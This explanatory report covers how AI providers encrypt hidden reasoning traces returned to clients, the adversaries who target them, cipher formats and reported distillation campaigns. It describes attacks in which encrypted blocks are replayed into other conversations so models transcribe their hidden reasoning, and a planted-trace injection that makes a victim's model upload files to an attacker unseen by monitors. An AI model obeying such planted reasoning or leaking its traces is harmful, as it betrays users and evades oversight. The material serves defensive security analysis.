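# Encryption, Attestation and Trusted Hardware for Protecting AI Reasoning Traces on Client Devices

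## What a reasoning trace is and why a copy goes to the client

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the full intermediate text that a large language model writes before its visible answer. In it, the model typically restates the problem, tries an approach or two, checks results and abandons whatever fails. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) all sell models that work this way. All three withhold the trace from their customers, largely because a competitor could use it to train its own model.

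All three also send the customer an encrypted copy. Encryption turns readable text into text that looks random, and a key, a short secret string, turns it back. The provider (the company that runs the model) keeps the key. The client (the customer's software and the device it runs on) receives an unreadable string, the encrypted block, and must return it unchanged with a later request. The trace is therefore stored, sometimes for months, on a machine whose owner must not read it. Protections for such a text range from standard encryption to processors that hide their memory from the machine's owner and methods of computing on data that stays encrypted.

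### Answer, summary and trace

Suppose someone asks how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, but not both. The outputs below are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Reasoning summary | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Counted the multiples of 3 and of 5 below 100, then removed the numbers divisible by both. | Below 100 means 1 to 99. Multiples of 3: 99/3 = 33. Multiples of 5: 100/5 = 20. No, 100 itself is out, so 19. Divisible by both means multiples of 15: 15, 30, 45, 60, 75, 90. Six. So 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. But that still counts each of the six once, and the question wants them gone. 46 − 6 = 40. Try it on a small range, 1 to 15: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 makes six. The formula gives 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. Good. 40. |

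The summary is accurate, but it leaves out the two slips and the check on a small range. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, explains that the summary is written by a different model from the one the customer requested, and that the reasoning model never receives it. Recent Claude models return the summary only if the developer asks for it, and no setting returns the raw trace. OpenAI also keeps the raw reasoning of its GPT models private and lets developers opt in to a summary. Both companies still charge customers for the whole trace.

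The hidden reasoning is often most of what a model writes. Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI says a trace usually runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Even trivial requests produce some reasoning. In OpenAI's 2025 tutorial *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, the small model o4-mini used 148 output tokens when asked for a joke, and 128 of them were reasoning.

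Competitors want this text for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or the reasoning of another. A language model learns from a text by adjusting its parameters so that each next token becomes more probable given the ones before it. Training on the answer alone therefore teaches the student model very little, because it can learn to put "40" after this question by memorizing the pair. Training on the trace gives it a target at every step. Each step is small enough for a weaker model to imitate, and several of them (testing the edge of the range, trying the formula on a case small enough to count by hand) carry over to other problems. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes traces as much denser in information than the output a user sees, and says they may reveal a developer's training techniques.

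Panfilov and colleagues give two reasons for secrecy besides preventing distillation: a readable trace can expose how a model decides to refuse a request, and it can contain harmful material that the final answer leaves out. In its tutorial, OpenAI gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries.

### Why a copy leaves the server

A provider sends the client a copy of the trace, despite the risk to secrecy, because a model has no memory between requests. The text it receives each time must include everything it is to take into account, so someone has to store the conversation between requests.

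Customers' software reaches a model through an API, an interface for requests from one program to another. Many of these APIs are stateless: they keep no conversation on the server, so the client has to store the history and resend all of it with every request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's main interface this way. For the model's earlier reasoning to be part of that history, the server has to send it to the client, and the client has to send it back. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that an encrypted block lets a provider hand hidden model state to a client that can neither read nor modify it, and get the state back later.

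Providers could instead keep the history on their own servers, and all three now offer this in some form. Google has gone furthest. According to API Evangelist (2026), a trade blog, Google's newer interface stores the conversation on its servers unless the developer opts out.

Some customers can't accept server storage. Zero data retention is a contractual arrangement for organizations with strict confidentiality rules. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises to keep neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. It enforces this by treating every request from such a customer as unstored, even one that explicitly asks for storage. A trace usually repeats parts of the prompt, so storing it would also break the promise. According to OpenAI's tutorial, the server instead decrypts in memory the encrypted reasoning that the customer returns, uses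 it to generate the next response and discards it without writing it to disk. It then encrypts any new reasoning and sends that back to the customer.

Zero data retention can't fully explain why the client gets a copy. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes the Fable and Mythos models from that arrangement unless the company expressly authorizes an exception, and requires 30 days of retention for them. Yet these models also return encrypted blocks. Although Anthropic keeps a record of each request, the ordinary Messages API doesn't look up the earlier conversation, so the client has to send it.

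Tool use makes the round trip hard to avoid. A tool is a function that the client offers to the model, such as a database search or a weather lookup. The model can't run the function itself, so it writes a call to it and the provider's response ends, possibly in the middle of a long piece of reasoning. The client runs the function and sends the result in a new request. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares the encrypted block to a "save state" in this situation. Without it, the model would see the function call and its result, but not the reasoning that led to the call.

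OpenAI reports in its tutorial that sending the reasoning back to the model improved results by about 3% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, with the same prompt and setup. That gain is modest, and it comes from models well over a year old. The providers' rules suggest that they consider the reasoning more important than this figure implies. Anthropic requires clients to return the reasoning blocks during tool use, and Google's Gemini 3 models reject a tool result that arrives without them.

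Newer models also make more use of old blocks. When OpenAI published its tutorial, its models ignored reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so a block was useful only until the current answer was complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models read this earlier reasoning by default, and so do Claude Opus models from version 4.5 onward. A client now has reason to keep every block it receives, to get the best results in a long conversation.

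### A weather query in two requests

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives a code example in which a user asks an application for the weather in Paris, and the application offers Claude a function named `get_weather`.

1. The client sends the first request. It contains the question and a description of the function, including the fact that it needs a city name.
2. On the provider's server, the model writes a trace and then a call to `get_weather` for Paris. The server encrypts the trace with the provider's key. This is where the encrypted block comes into being.
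3. The response goes to the client in two parts. One is a "thinking" block, which holds the encrypted trace and, if the developer asked for it, a readable summary. The other is the function call, with an identifying number.
4. The client stores both parts in its copy of the conversation. It then runs the function, which in Anthropic's example returns 88°F. The provider's server plays no part in this step.
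5. The client sends the second request: the original question, both parts of the earlier response exactly as they arrived, and the temperature. The encrypted block is now back with the provider.
6. The server verifies the block, decrypts it and puts the trace back in its place in the conversation. The model continues from there and reports 88°F, or 31°C. If it reasons further before answering, the response carries a new block.

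Only the server can read the trace, in steps 2 and 6. Between those steps, the client holds a string that it can copy, back up or log but can't interpret. The client also gains nothing by editing the summary. If a Claude model returns an empty summary field, the server ignores any text the client adds there and rebuilds the reasoning from the encrypted copy alone.

A task with twenty function calls repeats this exchange twenty times. Current Claude models can reason again after each result, so the client may end up holding twenty blocks. Gemini attaches a block to each call in a sequence, and the client has to return every block from the current turn.

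Each provider has its own name for the block:

- Anthropic puts it in a field called `signature`, which holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning and lets the server verify that Claude wrote it.
- OpenAI's field is `encrypted_content`, which carries reasoning forward when the server stores nothing; developers once had to request it under the name `reasoning.encrypted_content`, but stateless requests now return it by default.
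- Google's is the thought signature, which Google's *Thought signatures* defines as an encrypted representation of the model's internal thought process that preserves reasoning across the steps of a task.

Anthropic's name for the field, "signature", is a little misleading today. In 2025 Anthropic described the field only as a cryptographic token that verifies where a thinking block came from, which is roughly what a signature does, but the field now also carries the block's text. Google's wording is vaguer than Anthropic's, since a "representation" of reasoning need not be a word-for-word copy. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, every reasoning step in Google's newer interface has a signature, even when the model has done very little reasoning, while the summary is optional.

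Panfilov and colleagues attribute three functions to these blocks. Confidentiality keeps competitors from harvesting traces in bulk, and statelessness saves the provider the cost of storing them. Integrity lets the server detect changes to a trace. Otherwise, a client could rewrite the trace between steps 4 and 5 to insert reasoning that the model never produced, and the model would continue as if the reasoning were its own.

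### Three meanings of "processed on the client"

People who speak of reasoning "on the client" can mean quite different things, and the difference decides which protections are relevant.

In the weather example, the client stores a block it can't read and later returns it. The client does no computation on the reasoning and needs no key. Providers' deployed protections for traces apply to this arrangement, and their strength depends on how the provider encrypts the block and which returned blocks its server accepts.

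A client may also display readable text about the reasoning, such as a summary in a chat window. Encryption can't protect that text from the customer, who is supposed to read it. The provider can only control how much it reveals. Anthropic, for example, now leaves the summary out by default on its recent models.

Finally, the client may run the model itself. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this with OpenAI's gpt-oss models, because their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are public. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains where the raw trace appears in the output and tells developers to keep it through a tool call and drop it once the final answer is out. This resembles the weather query, except that everything is in plain text on the developer's own machine.

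OpenAI gave up secrecy for those models when it published them. Running a secret model on a customer's device would be much harder, because the device would have to produce the trace in readable form before anything could encrypt it. Trusted hardware is mainly useful in this case. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor whose memory should be unreadable to the rest of the machine, including the operating system. In principle, both the model and its trace could stay inside it. A client that only carries a sealed block back and forth has much less use for such hardware, since neither the key nor the readable trace is ever on the device.

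## Who might extract the trace, and from where

The client in the weather example stores the block, returns it unchanged and doesn't try to read it, as the provider hopes. Others who hold a block may try to read it, and a protection that stops one of them can be useless against another. For example, a server that accepts a block only from the account that received it will reject the block from a stranger who found it online, but this check doesn't hinder a customer who wants to read the traces from their own account.

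### Four adversaries

| Adversary | What it holds | What it can ask of the API | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distiller: a paying customer who wants traces to train a model | Its own blocks and the conversations around them, often across thousands of accounts | Anything a customer can ask, including requests with an edited or invented history | Readable traces, cheaply and in bulk |
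| Finder: a third party who comes across someone else's published or leaked transcript | Another customer's blocks, plus an ordinary account of its own | To process those blocks in its own requests | Private data from the trace |
| Planter: someone who hides a block in a transcript that another user will resume | An account, and a transcript to publish or share | To generate a block whose trace contains an instruction | The other user's model carries out the instruction |
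| Device owner: someone whose machine runs the provider's model or code | The processor, its memory and any secrets the software needs | Little or nothing; at most, to release a key to the device | The trace, the key or the model's weights |

The distiller, the finder and the planter all work through the provider's API. Panfilov and colleagues assume that such attackers can't see the provider's servers or the model's weights, and that they send requests like any other customer. Their attacks work only if some model from the same provider accepts the block.

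A distiller can use training data with gaps and errors, so an extraction method that works on one request in ten is good enough if requests are cheap. A defense can therefore work against a distiller by making traces expensive to extract, even if extraction remains possible. Some paying customers instead want harmful details that the answer leaves out, and for them one success may be enough. Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about cars that are easy to steal but to output only advice for car makers. The answer was harmless, but the trace discussed the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

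A finder may also need to recover only one useful item, such as a working password. Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to remove all passwords from a project before publishing it, and the model lists those passwords in its trace. The developer then publishes the cleaned project with the session log, which still contains the trace in a block that the developer can delete but can't inspect or edit. Panfilov and colleagues recovered 62 API keys (passwords for programs) and 33 ordinary passwords from sessions that real users had published. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attempts to copy a model don't typically put average users at risk. That is fair for a distiller who asks its own questions, but it doesn't cover a finder who extracts traces from other people's sessions.

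The planter prompts a model so that its trace repeats an instruction, and the provider's server encrypts that trace like any other, so the planter doesn't have to decrypt or forge anything. The planter then inserts the encrypted block into a transcript of, say, a long research task, which other people may prefer to resume because starting over would be expensive. The victim's model treats the planted text as its own earlier reasoning. In one demonstration by Panfilov and colleagues, the user asked for a script to edit a slide, and the model produced one that also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server. Neither the user nor a program monitoring the visible conversation could have seen the instruction.

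Of the four adversaries, only the device owner can attack without using the provider's server. A provider can log API requests, ban accounts and change what its server accepts, but it cannot use these controls against someone examining a computer at home. This adversary matters only once a provider puts a secret model, or code that handles readable traces, on a customer's machine.

### Four properties of a block

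An encrypted block can be "secure" in several senses, and an invented example shows how they differ. A company uses a model to check its bills. On Monday the model examines a bill for office chairs, and its trace ends with "Supplier and amount match the order. Safe to pay." The server encrypts the trace and sends the block to the company's computer, where a dishonest employee finds it.

Confidentiality means nobody without the key can read the trace. The employee sees random-looking characters and can't tell whether the model approved the bill.

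Integrity means that the server notices any alteration. If the employee changes a single character, the server rejects the block.

Authenticity of context means that the server accepts a block only in its original conversation, from the same account and with a suitable model. If the employee copies the block, unaltered, into a conversation about a forged bill and the server accepts it, the model treats "Safe to pay" as its own conclusion about that bill.

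Freshness means that the server accepts a block only while it is current. On Tuesday the company cancels the order, and in the original conversation the model writes a new trace concluding that the bill must not be paid. The employee deletes Tuesday's messages and resends the conversation as it stood on Monday. The account, model and earlier messages all match, so Monday's block passes a check on context. To reject it, the server would need a record that a newer state exists.

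Monday's block can keep its confidentiality and integrity and still give the server false information about both the forged bill and the cancelled order. The tamper check only detects changes to the characters in the block, and the employee hasn't changed any.

Without authenticity of context, the provider can lose confidentiality as well. Someone who moves a block into a new conversation can ask the model there to copy out its earlier reasoning. The server decrypts the trace for the model, which writes it into the visible answer without the attacker having to break the encryption. In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues recovered the text of many blocks from all three providers by replaying them into weaker models.

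Freshness is harder to provide on a stateless API. Secure chat protocols commonly number their messages so that the recipient can refuse a number it has already seen, but a stateless server keeps no record of the numbers. Honest clients also resend every old block with each new request, so the server can't treat repetition as a sign of an attack. An expiry date inside the block would limit how long a stolen transcript stays useful, but it would also cut off an honest user who returns to a conversation after the deadline. The lack of freshness particularly helps a distiller, who can submit the same block in many differently worded requests until one works.

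Different adversaries call for different checks on context. A server that ties blocks to accounts stops the finder and the planter, because the block arrives from the wrong account. It doesn't stop a distiller who stays in one account, so the server must also check the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the company's two recent checks in similar terms. One targets distillers who edit the messages before a block. The other makes a block readable only to the account that created it or to a linked one, which protects shared and leaked transcripts. The account check also hinders distillers who lose an account and try to use its transcripts from a new one.

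None of the four properties is any help once a device owner can read the memory in which the decrypted trace sits.

### Protecting a text from the machine's owner

Confidential computing processes data inside hardware that shields it from whoever runs the machine. AI systems usually use it to protect the user's data from the provider. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a chat system of this kind. The user's messages travel encrypted to a cloud server and are decrypted only inside the protected memory of its processors. The researchers trust the chip makers, Nvidia and AMD, but not the cloud company or the people who run the data center. They also trust the user's own computer, assuming that no attacker can run code on it.

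That assumption about the user's computer is false for a trace on a client device, because the person to keep out owns the machine, chooses its operating system and can run any code on it. The secret here belongs to the provider, whereas Biderman and colleagues wanted to keep the provider out.

A chip that protects users well in a data center may protect a provider poorly when it sits in a customer's office. A cloud company has physical possession of its servers and could attack them, but its staff would have to sabotage their own product, and the company would lose customers if the attack were discovered. A device owner risks much less, and can buy several machines, ruin a few and spend months on physical attacks with nobody watching.

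The burden of checking also shifts from the user to the provider. In the system that Biderman and colleagues built, the user's software asks the server for signed proof of what the server is running, and can disconnect before sending anything private. With the roles reversed, the provider must demand such proof from every customer's machine, including old and badly maintained ones, and refuse those that fail.

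A failure of protection can also do more damage on a client device than in a data center, where it exposes users' conversations on the affected machines. If a secret model leaks from one customer's device, it is no longer secret on any of them, because every device holds the same weights. Stolen traces are a smaller loss because the owner gets only those produced on that device, though someone collecting them for distillation could run it continuously.

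Companies usually sell trusted hardware as a way to protect a customer's data from the cloud provider, but even then the protection depends on who controls the surrounding software. Biderman and colleagues ran their demonstration on Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose virtual-machine code is closed, so in practice users still had to trust Azure. On a client device, the customer would control most of the surrounding software.

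### What the providers report about distillation

Of the four adversaries, the distiller has left by far the most evidence and has a measurable reason to want exact traces. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, compared student models that started from the same pretrained model. Some learned only from what customers can see (answers, summaries and tool use), while others also learned from the teacher's exact traces. The students trained on the traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests and kept an advantage after further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

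All three providers made public accusations in February 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that tried to make Gemini models output their full reasoning in the user's language. It did not say who was behind the campaign, but it blamed such attempts in general on private companies and researchers around the world. In a memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and, according to the Taipei Times (2026), reported "new, obfuscated methods" for evading its defenses.

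The most detailed of these accounts, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese companies, attributing over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of this had little to do with hidden traces. MiniMax mainly wanted Claude's visible work in coding and tool use. One of DeepSeek's techniques was to ask Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which yields a plausible reconstruction rather than the original trace. Only Moonshot tried to extract Claude's actual reasoning, and it did so in a later phase.

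By the summer, traces had become a main target. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes the largest campaign it describes to Alibaba, which added a fixed prompt to each request so that Claude wrote its reasoning into the visible text before answering. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the encrypted blocks, opened new sessions and had Claude turn the blocks back into readable traces. Another operator tried over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger attack on the few that worked.

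OpenAI described a similar attack the same month in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, stressing that the operators did not break its encryption. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, one of their methods was to copy encrypted reasoning into another conversation and ask the model there to transcribe it.

| Statement, 2026 | Accused | Accounts | Volume |
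|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February | Nobody named | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | More than 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Over 23 million exchanges, May to July |
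| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July |
| OpenAI, September, in The Tribune | A core group linked to Moonshot | Over 4,000 in two days; over 15,000 in a wider cluster | 16,000 requests in two days |

These figures can't be added into a total, and they don't measure how many traces were stolen, because an exchange may contain no reasoning and an attempt may fail. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate. Counts for the same company also vary with the period covered. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* cites an earlier Anthropic figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That figure partly overlaps with the 151 million.

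All of these numbers come from the providers themselves. Anthropic attributes campaigns by matching internet addresses, request metadata and other records that outsiders can't examine. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

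The accusers also have interests at stake. Anthropic's February report uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China, and Caixin Global (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as leading advocates of a US investigation into Chinese distillation. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, includes the taunt "How the turn tables". AI companies, including Anthropic, have faced copyright lawsuits over their own training data.

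A little evidence comes from outside the companies. When Panfilov and colleagues started Kimi K3's reasoning with a short piece of a recovered Claude trace, its later reasoning and answers shifted toward Claude's style. Another model, Inkling, showed no comparable effect. This fits the accusation but doesn't prove it, since Kimi could have picked up Claude's style from published text. It seems safe to believe that distillers seek traces on a large scale, because three competing providers describe similar methods and independent researchers showed that replaying blocks worked. The exact volumes and the names of the culprits come mostly from the providers' own claims.

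Anthropic and OpenAI report that their defenses have since improved. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that distillers now harvest around 90 to 99% less data. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attacks that tried to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. A 90% cut to a campaign of 151 million exchanges would still leave about 15 million, close to the total that alarmed Anthropic in February.

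### Whether to hide traces at all

Panfilov and colleagues consider it an open question whether providers should encrypt reasoning at all. They argue that encrypted blocks protect the vendor at the user's expense, because users can't tell which of their data a trace has retained or how it influenced what the model did. The planter's attack also depends on users being unable to read the trace, since a victim who could read the planted instruction might notice it. Safety researchers outside the companies are affected too, because they have to study commercial models mostly without their traces. The recovered texts briefly let them see how a model reasons about its own alignment, or about the program that grades its work. Secrecy leaves this oversight to a few people inside the companies.

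Hiding traces also protects the providers' market position. Anthropic says fairly openly that distillation lets foreign competitors close a lead that it wants American companies to keep. It also argues that distillation is a safety risk, because a student model can acquire the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. OpenAI likewise warns that such a model might help with cyberattacks when the teacher would refuse.

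The safety argument is strongest against bulk collection and much weaker against a customer who wants to read one trace about their own affairs, but a provider can't easily tell the two apart. Anthropic gives the example of a distiller's prompt that asks for a careful data analysis with "complete and transparent reasoning". The prompt is harmless by itself and becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

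Publishing the traces could also make them less informative. Panfilov and colleagues note that developers train models to keep harmful material out of their answers but have reason not to train the reasoning in the same way, because doing so might make the traces less useful for monitoring the model. If every customer could read the traces, each dangerous or embarrassing passage would give the provider a reason to train the model not to produce similar ones.

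A provider could partly answer the objection by letting outside auditors read traces on its servers while customers continue to receive encrypted blocks. That would restore some independent oversight, but customers still could not find out what a model had written about them.

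## How providers encrypt the trace they send out

Authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD), a standard technique that also protects most web traffic, provides an encrypted block's confidentiality and integrity. *RFC 5116 Authenticated Encryption* (McGrew, 2008) defines a common interface for AEAD algorithms, so that a program can switch between them without a redesign. Anthropic's blocks appear to use an algorithm of this kind. OpenAI's appear to use a simpler design that also provides confidentiality and integrity but does not support associated data.

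### From a trace to an encrypted block

In the usual notation, encryption takes four inputs and produces two outputs:

C, T = Enc(K, N, A, P)

- K is the key, typically 128 or 256 random bits that only the provider knows.
- N is the nonce, a number that the server uses only once with that key. It isn't secret and travels with the block.
- A is the associated data: information that the server doesn't need to hide but wants to protect from changes, such as a version number.
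- P is the plaintext, here the reasoning trace.
- C is the ciphertext, the unreadable version of P.
- T is the tag, a short checksum that nobody can compute without the key.

The most widely used algorithm of this type is AES-GCM, according to Preuß Mattsson, in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)*. AES is a cipher that turns 16 bytes into 16 other bytes under the control of a key, and GCM is a procedure for applying it to longer texts. NIST, the US standards institute, specified the procedure in SP 800-38D, published in 2007. To encrypt a trace this way, the server takes five steps:

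1. It chooses a nonce that it has never used with this key. NIST recommends a length of 96 bits, or 12 bytes.
2. It attaches a counter to the nonce and encrypts the result with AES, then raises the counter by one and repeats, until it has as much output as there is trace. This random-looking output is the keystream.
3. It combines the keystream with the trace by XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The result is C, which is exactly as long as the trace.
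4. It computes a checksum over A, C and their lengths, using a secret number derived from the key, and encrypts the checksum. The result is T.
5. It sends N, C and T to the client, along with any part of A that it couldn't reconstruct later.

To decrypt a block, the server runs Dec(K, N, A, C, T). It recomputes the tag from the key, the nonce, the associated data and the ciphertext it has received, and compares the result with the T in the block. If the tags differ by even one bit, Dec returns only an error, which NIST calls FAIL. The error doesn't identify which input is wrong. If the tags match, Dec applies the same keystream again to recover the plaintext P and returns it.

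The tag is necessary because ciphertext made with XOR alone is easy to manipulate. Take the company that uses a model to check its bills, and suppose the trace ends with "Do not pay." The dishonest employee can't read the block but guesses the ending. "Safe to pay" also has 11 characters, so the employee works out which bits differ between the two phrases and flips those bits at the end of the ciphertext. The tag makes Dec return FAIL on the altered block, which the server would otherwise decrypt to a trace ending in "Safe to pay".

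Associated data extends this check to facts outside the trace, and the server doesn't have to send those facts if it can reconstruct them. For instance, the server could use the account number as A when it encrypts a trace. When a block comes back, the server would use the number of the account that made the request as A, so a block from a different account would fail the check even if nobody had altered it.

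### What the security definitions guarantee

Cryptographers define confidentiality through a game. An attacker writes two texts of equal length, the server picks one at random and encrypts it, and the attacker must identify which one it was. The attacker may also ask for encryptions of any other texts. An algorithm is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better than guessing. This requirement is strong because it means the ciphertext reveals nothing about the wording.

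For integrity, the attacker collects as many valid blocks as it likes, then tries to produce one that Dec accepts with a combination of N, A, C and T that the server never issued. A random guess at a 128-bit tag has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success. According to NIST, an attacker can raise this with GCM to about n in 2¹²⁸, where n is the combined length of the ciphertext and associated data in 16-byte pieces. For a trace of 40,000 bytes, n is about 2,500, so the chance is still about one in 10³⁵.

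Neither definition covers replay. A block that the server issued last week isn't new, so accepting it again doesn't count as a forgery. The stronger versions of the confidentiality game let the attacker have any ciphertext decrypted except the one under attack, since decrypting that one would win the game immediately. A stateless API can't make that exception, because it has to decrypt the blocks that clients return.

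The definitions don't require encryption to hide length either, which is why the two texts in the game must be equally long. With AES-GCM, a trace of 12,000 bytes becomes a ciphertext of 12,000 bytes, so anyone who holds the block can tell how long the trace is.

### What outsiders know about the deployed formats

No provider had described its encryption in detail by July 2026, according to Panfilov and colleagues, and none appears to have published a full specification since. Anthropic's documentation on preserved thinking, as it stood in early December, explains which changes make a block unusable but not which cipher the company uses or how many customers share a key. Most public knowledge of the formats therefore comes from experiments on the blocks.

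Matthew Green ran the best-known of these tests over a weekend in May 2026 and reported the results on Cryptography Engineering. He altered blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic and sent them back. Any change to the random-looking data produced an error, and the blocks grew or shrank with the amount of reasoning. Both observations fit authenticated encryption but don't identify the algorithm, since any sound one would behave the same way.

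Green guessed that OpenAI's blocks follow Fernet, a public format for encrypted tokens. *Fernet spec* defines a token as a version number, the time of creation, a random starting value used as the nonce, the ciphertext and a 256-bit tag. Fernet encrypts with AES in an older mode called CBC and computes the tag with a separate key.

A sample block in OpenAI's 2025 tutorial supports the guess. It starts with `gAAAAABoISQ2`, which is Base64, the usual way of writing binary data as text. These characters decode to Fernet's version number followed by a time, 22:27:02 UTC on May 11, 2025. The sample's ID contains a time one second earlier. An ordinary Fernet token in a Hackage library's documentation also starts with `gAAAAAB`. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it confirms only the layout of the first few bytes, and OpenAI may have changed or extended the rest.

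If the blocks are plain Fernet tokens, anyone who finds one can read when the server created it. The format also lets a server reject tokens older than a chosen age, but no public evidence shows whether OpenAI does this. Because Fernet doesn't support associated data, OpenAI would have to put an account or conversation number inside the encrypted text or send it separately.

An error message from early 2026 suggests that OpenAI did attach such a number. In *Incident Report*, Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) described failures in LiteLLM, their software for distributing requests among several model deployments. When LiteLLM sent a block to a deployment under a different OpenAI organization, the server rejected it because the "organization_id did not match the target organization". They concluded that OpenAI encrypts each block with a key belonging to the organization.

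The wording of the error doesn't require that. A wrong key would have produced only FAIL, so the server must have found an organization number in the block or next to it. In *Codex App*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about the same error, one commenter also infers that the server opens a common outer layer before it compares the numbers. One shared key and a simple comparison would be enough to produce the error. But separate keys remain possible, because the number could also travel unencrypted and the server could use it to choose the key.

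The incident is also hard to reconcile with Green's tests three months later, in which OpenAI accepted blocks from a different account. Perhaps the check covered only some accounts or some routes into the API, or OpenAI had removed it by then. No public explanation resolves the discrepancy.

Anthropic's format has more parts. Green found several unreadable fields, and the server rejects a block if someone changes one of them or swaps it for the same field from another block. Green could alter the rest of the block freely. The nonces are 12 bytes long, which fits AES-GCM or its main rival, ChaCha20-Poly1305, and Green thought them "probably a bit too short".

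Anthropic tells developers in its guide not to interpret the field, but a sample in the guide is consistent with Green's description. The characters `EosnCkYICxIM` decode to nine bytes. Read as Protocol Buffers, a common format for packing data, these bytes indicate a 5,003-byte body containing a 12-byte field, presumably the nonce.

Anthropic calls the whole string a signature, but Green tested a 64-byte field that might have held one and concluded that there was no actual signature. A digital signature is created with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Anthropic does not need outsiders to verify a block, and its own servers hold the secret key, so an AEAD tag can authenticate the block with less computation.

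Green's post doesn't cover Google, and the structure of its thought signatures is less well documented.

### How many customers share a key

A provider could encrypt every block for every customer with one global key. Any of its servers could then read any block, which helps when a customer switches models or one data center takes over from another. Green inferred that OpenAI and Anthropic probably did this, because each accepted blocks from a different account. Panfilov and colleagues reached the same conclusion about all three providers.

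The tests prove that the servers didn't check whether a block belonged to the account making the request. A global key is the simplest explanation, but not the only one. A server could keep a key for each account, read the account number in a block's header and fetch the matching key without comparing that number with the account making the request. Blocks would still move freely between accounts.

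The account check on Claude Fable 5.2 and three other recent models does not prove that each account has its own key. Anthropic can also leave out a block from another account if that account is no longer in good standing, which requires the server to know which account produced the block. The server could read this from an account number inside the block, even if all accounts shared one key.

Giving each account a key doesn't require a large database of keys. A key derivation function takes a master key and a label and computes a new key that looks random:

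K_account = KDF(K_master, account number)

The same inputs always give the same key, so the server can recompute it for each request and then discard it. Someone who steals the derived key can't use it to compute the master key or another account's key. Deriving a key takes very little compute compared with running a language model.

A key for each conversation works the same way, with a conversation number added to the label. A stateless API keeps no record of conversations, so the server has to create the number and send it to the client, and the client has to return it. NIST requires that no outsider can make a key derivation repeat its earlier inputs, which is a reason not to let the client choose the number. Users also copy and branch conversations, and old blocks become unreadable if a branch gets a new number.

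| Key scope | Main cost | What a thief gains from one key |
|---|---|---|
| One global key | Frequent replacement; every server that handles blocks needs access to it | All customers' blocks from the period when the key was in use |
| A key per account, derived from a master key | Blocks stop working when a customer changes accounts | One account's blocks |
| A key per conversation, derived from a master key | The server needs a reliable conversation number; copies and branches may lose their reasoning | One conversation's blocks |

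With either kind of derived key, anyone who steals the master key can decrypt every trace. Derivation therefore helps only if the provider protects the master key better than the derived keys. The provider could keep the master key in a dedicated security chip that gives ordinary servers only the derived key they need for the current request.

A stolen key does more damage here than in many other systems. Clients may have stored blocks for months, and the thief can decrypt any old block encrypted with that key, whether it comes from a published transcript or a hacked laptop. The thief can also forge traces with valid tags, because AEAD uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Green pointed out that a global key would be a particular problem for customers with zero data retention, because the same key would protect their reasoning and everyone else's.

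Restricting a key caused problems for LiteLLM's users. The first request in a conversation succeeded, but a follow-up failed if it went to a deployment under another organization. Kankute and colleagues fixed this by labeling each block with the deployment it came from, so that their software can send the block back there.

Anthropic makes most models' blocks interchangeable between its own API and the versions that Amazon and Google sell, so servers on several platforms must be able to decrypt the same blocks. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026), responses from one platform caused errors on another for several hours in January 2026, and the company advised customers not to mix platforms until it had fixed the fault. It didn't give the cause, which may not have involved keys.

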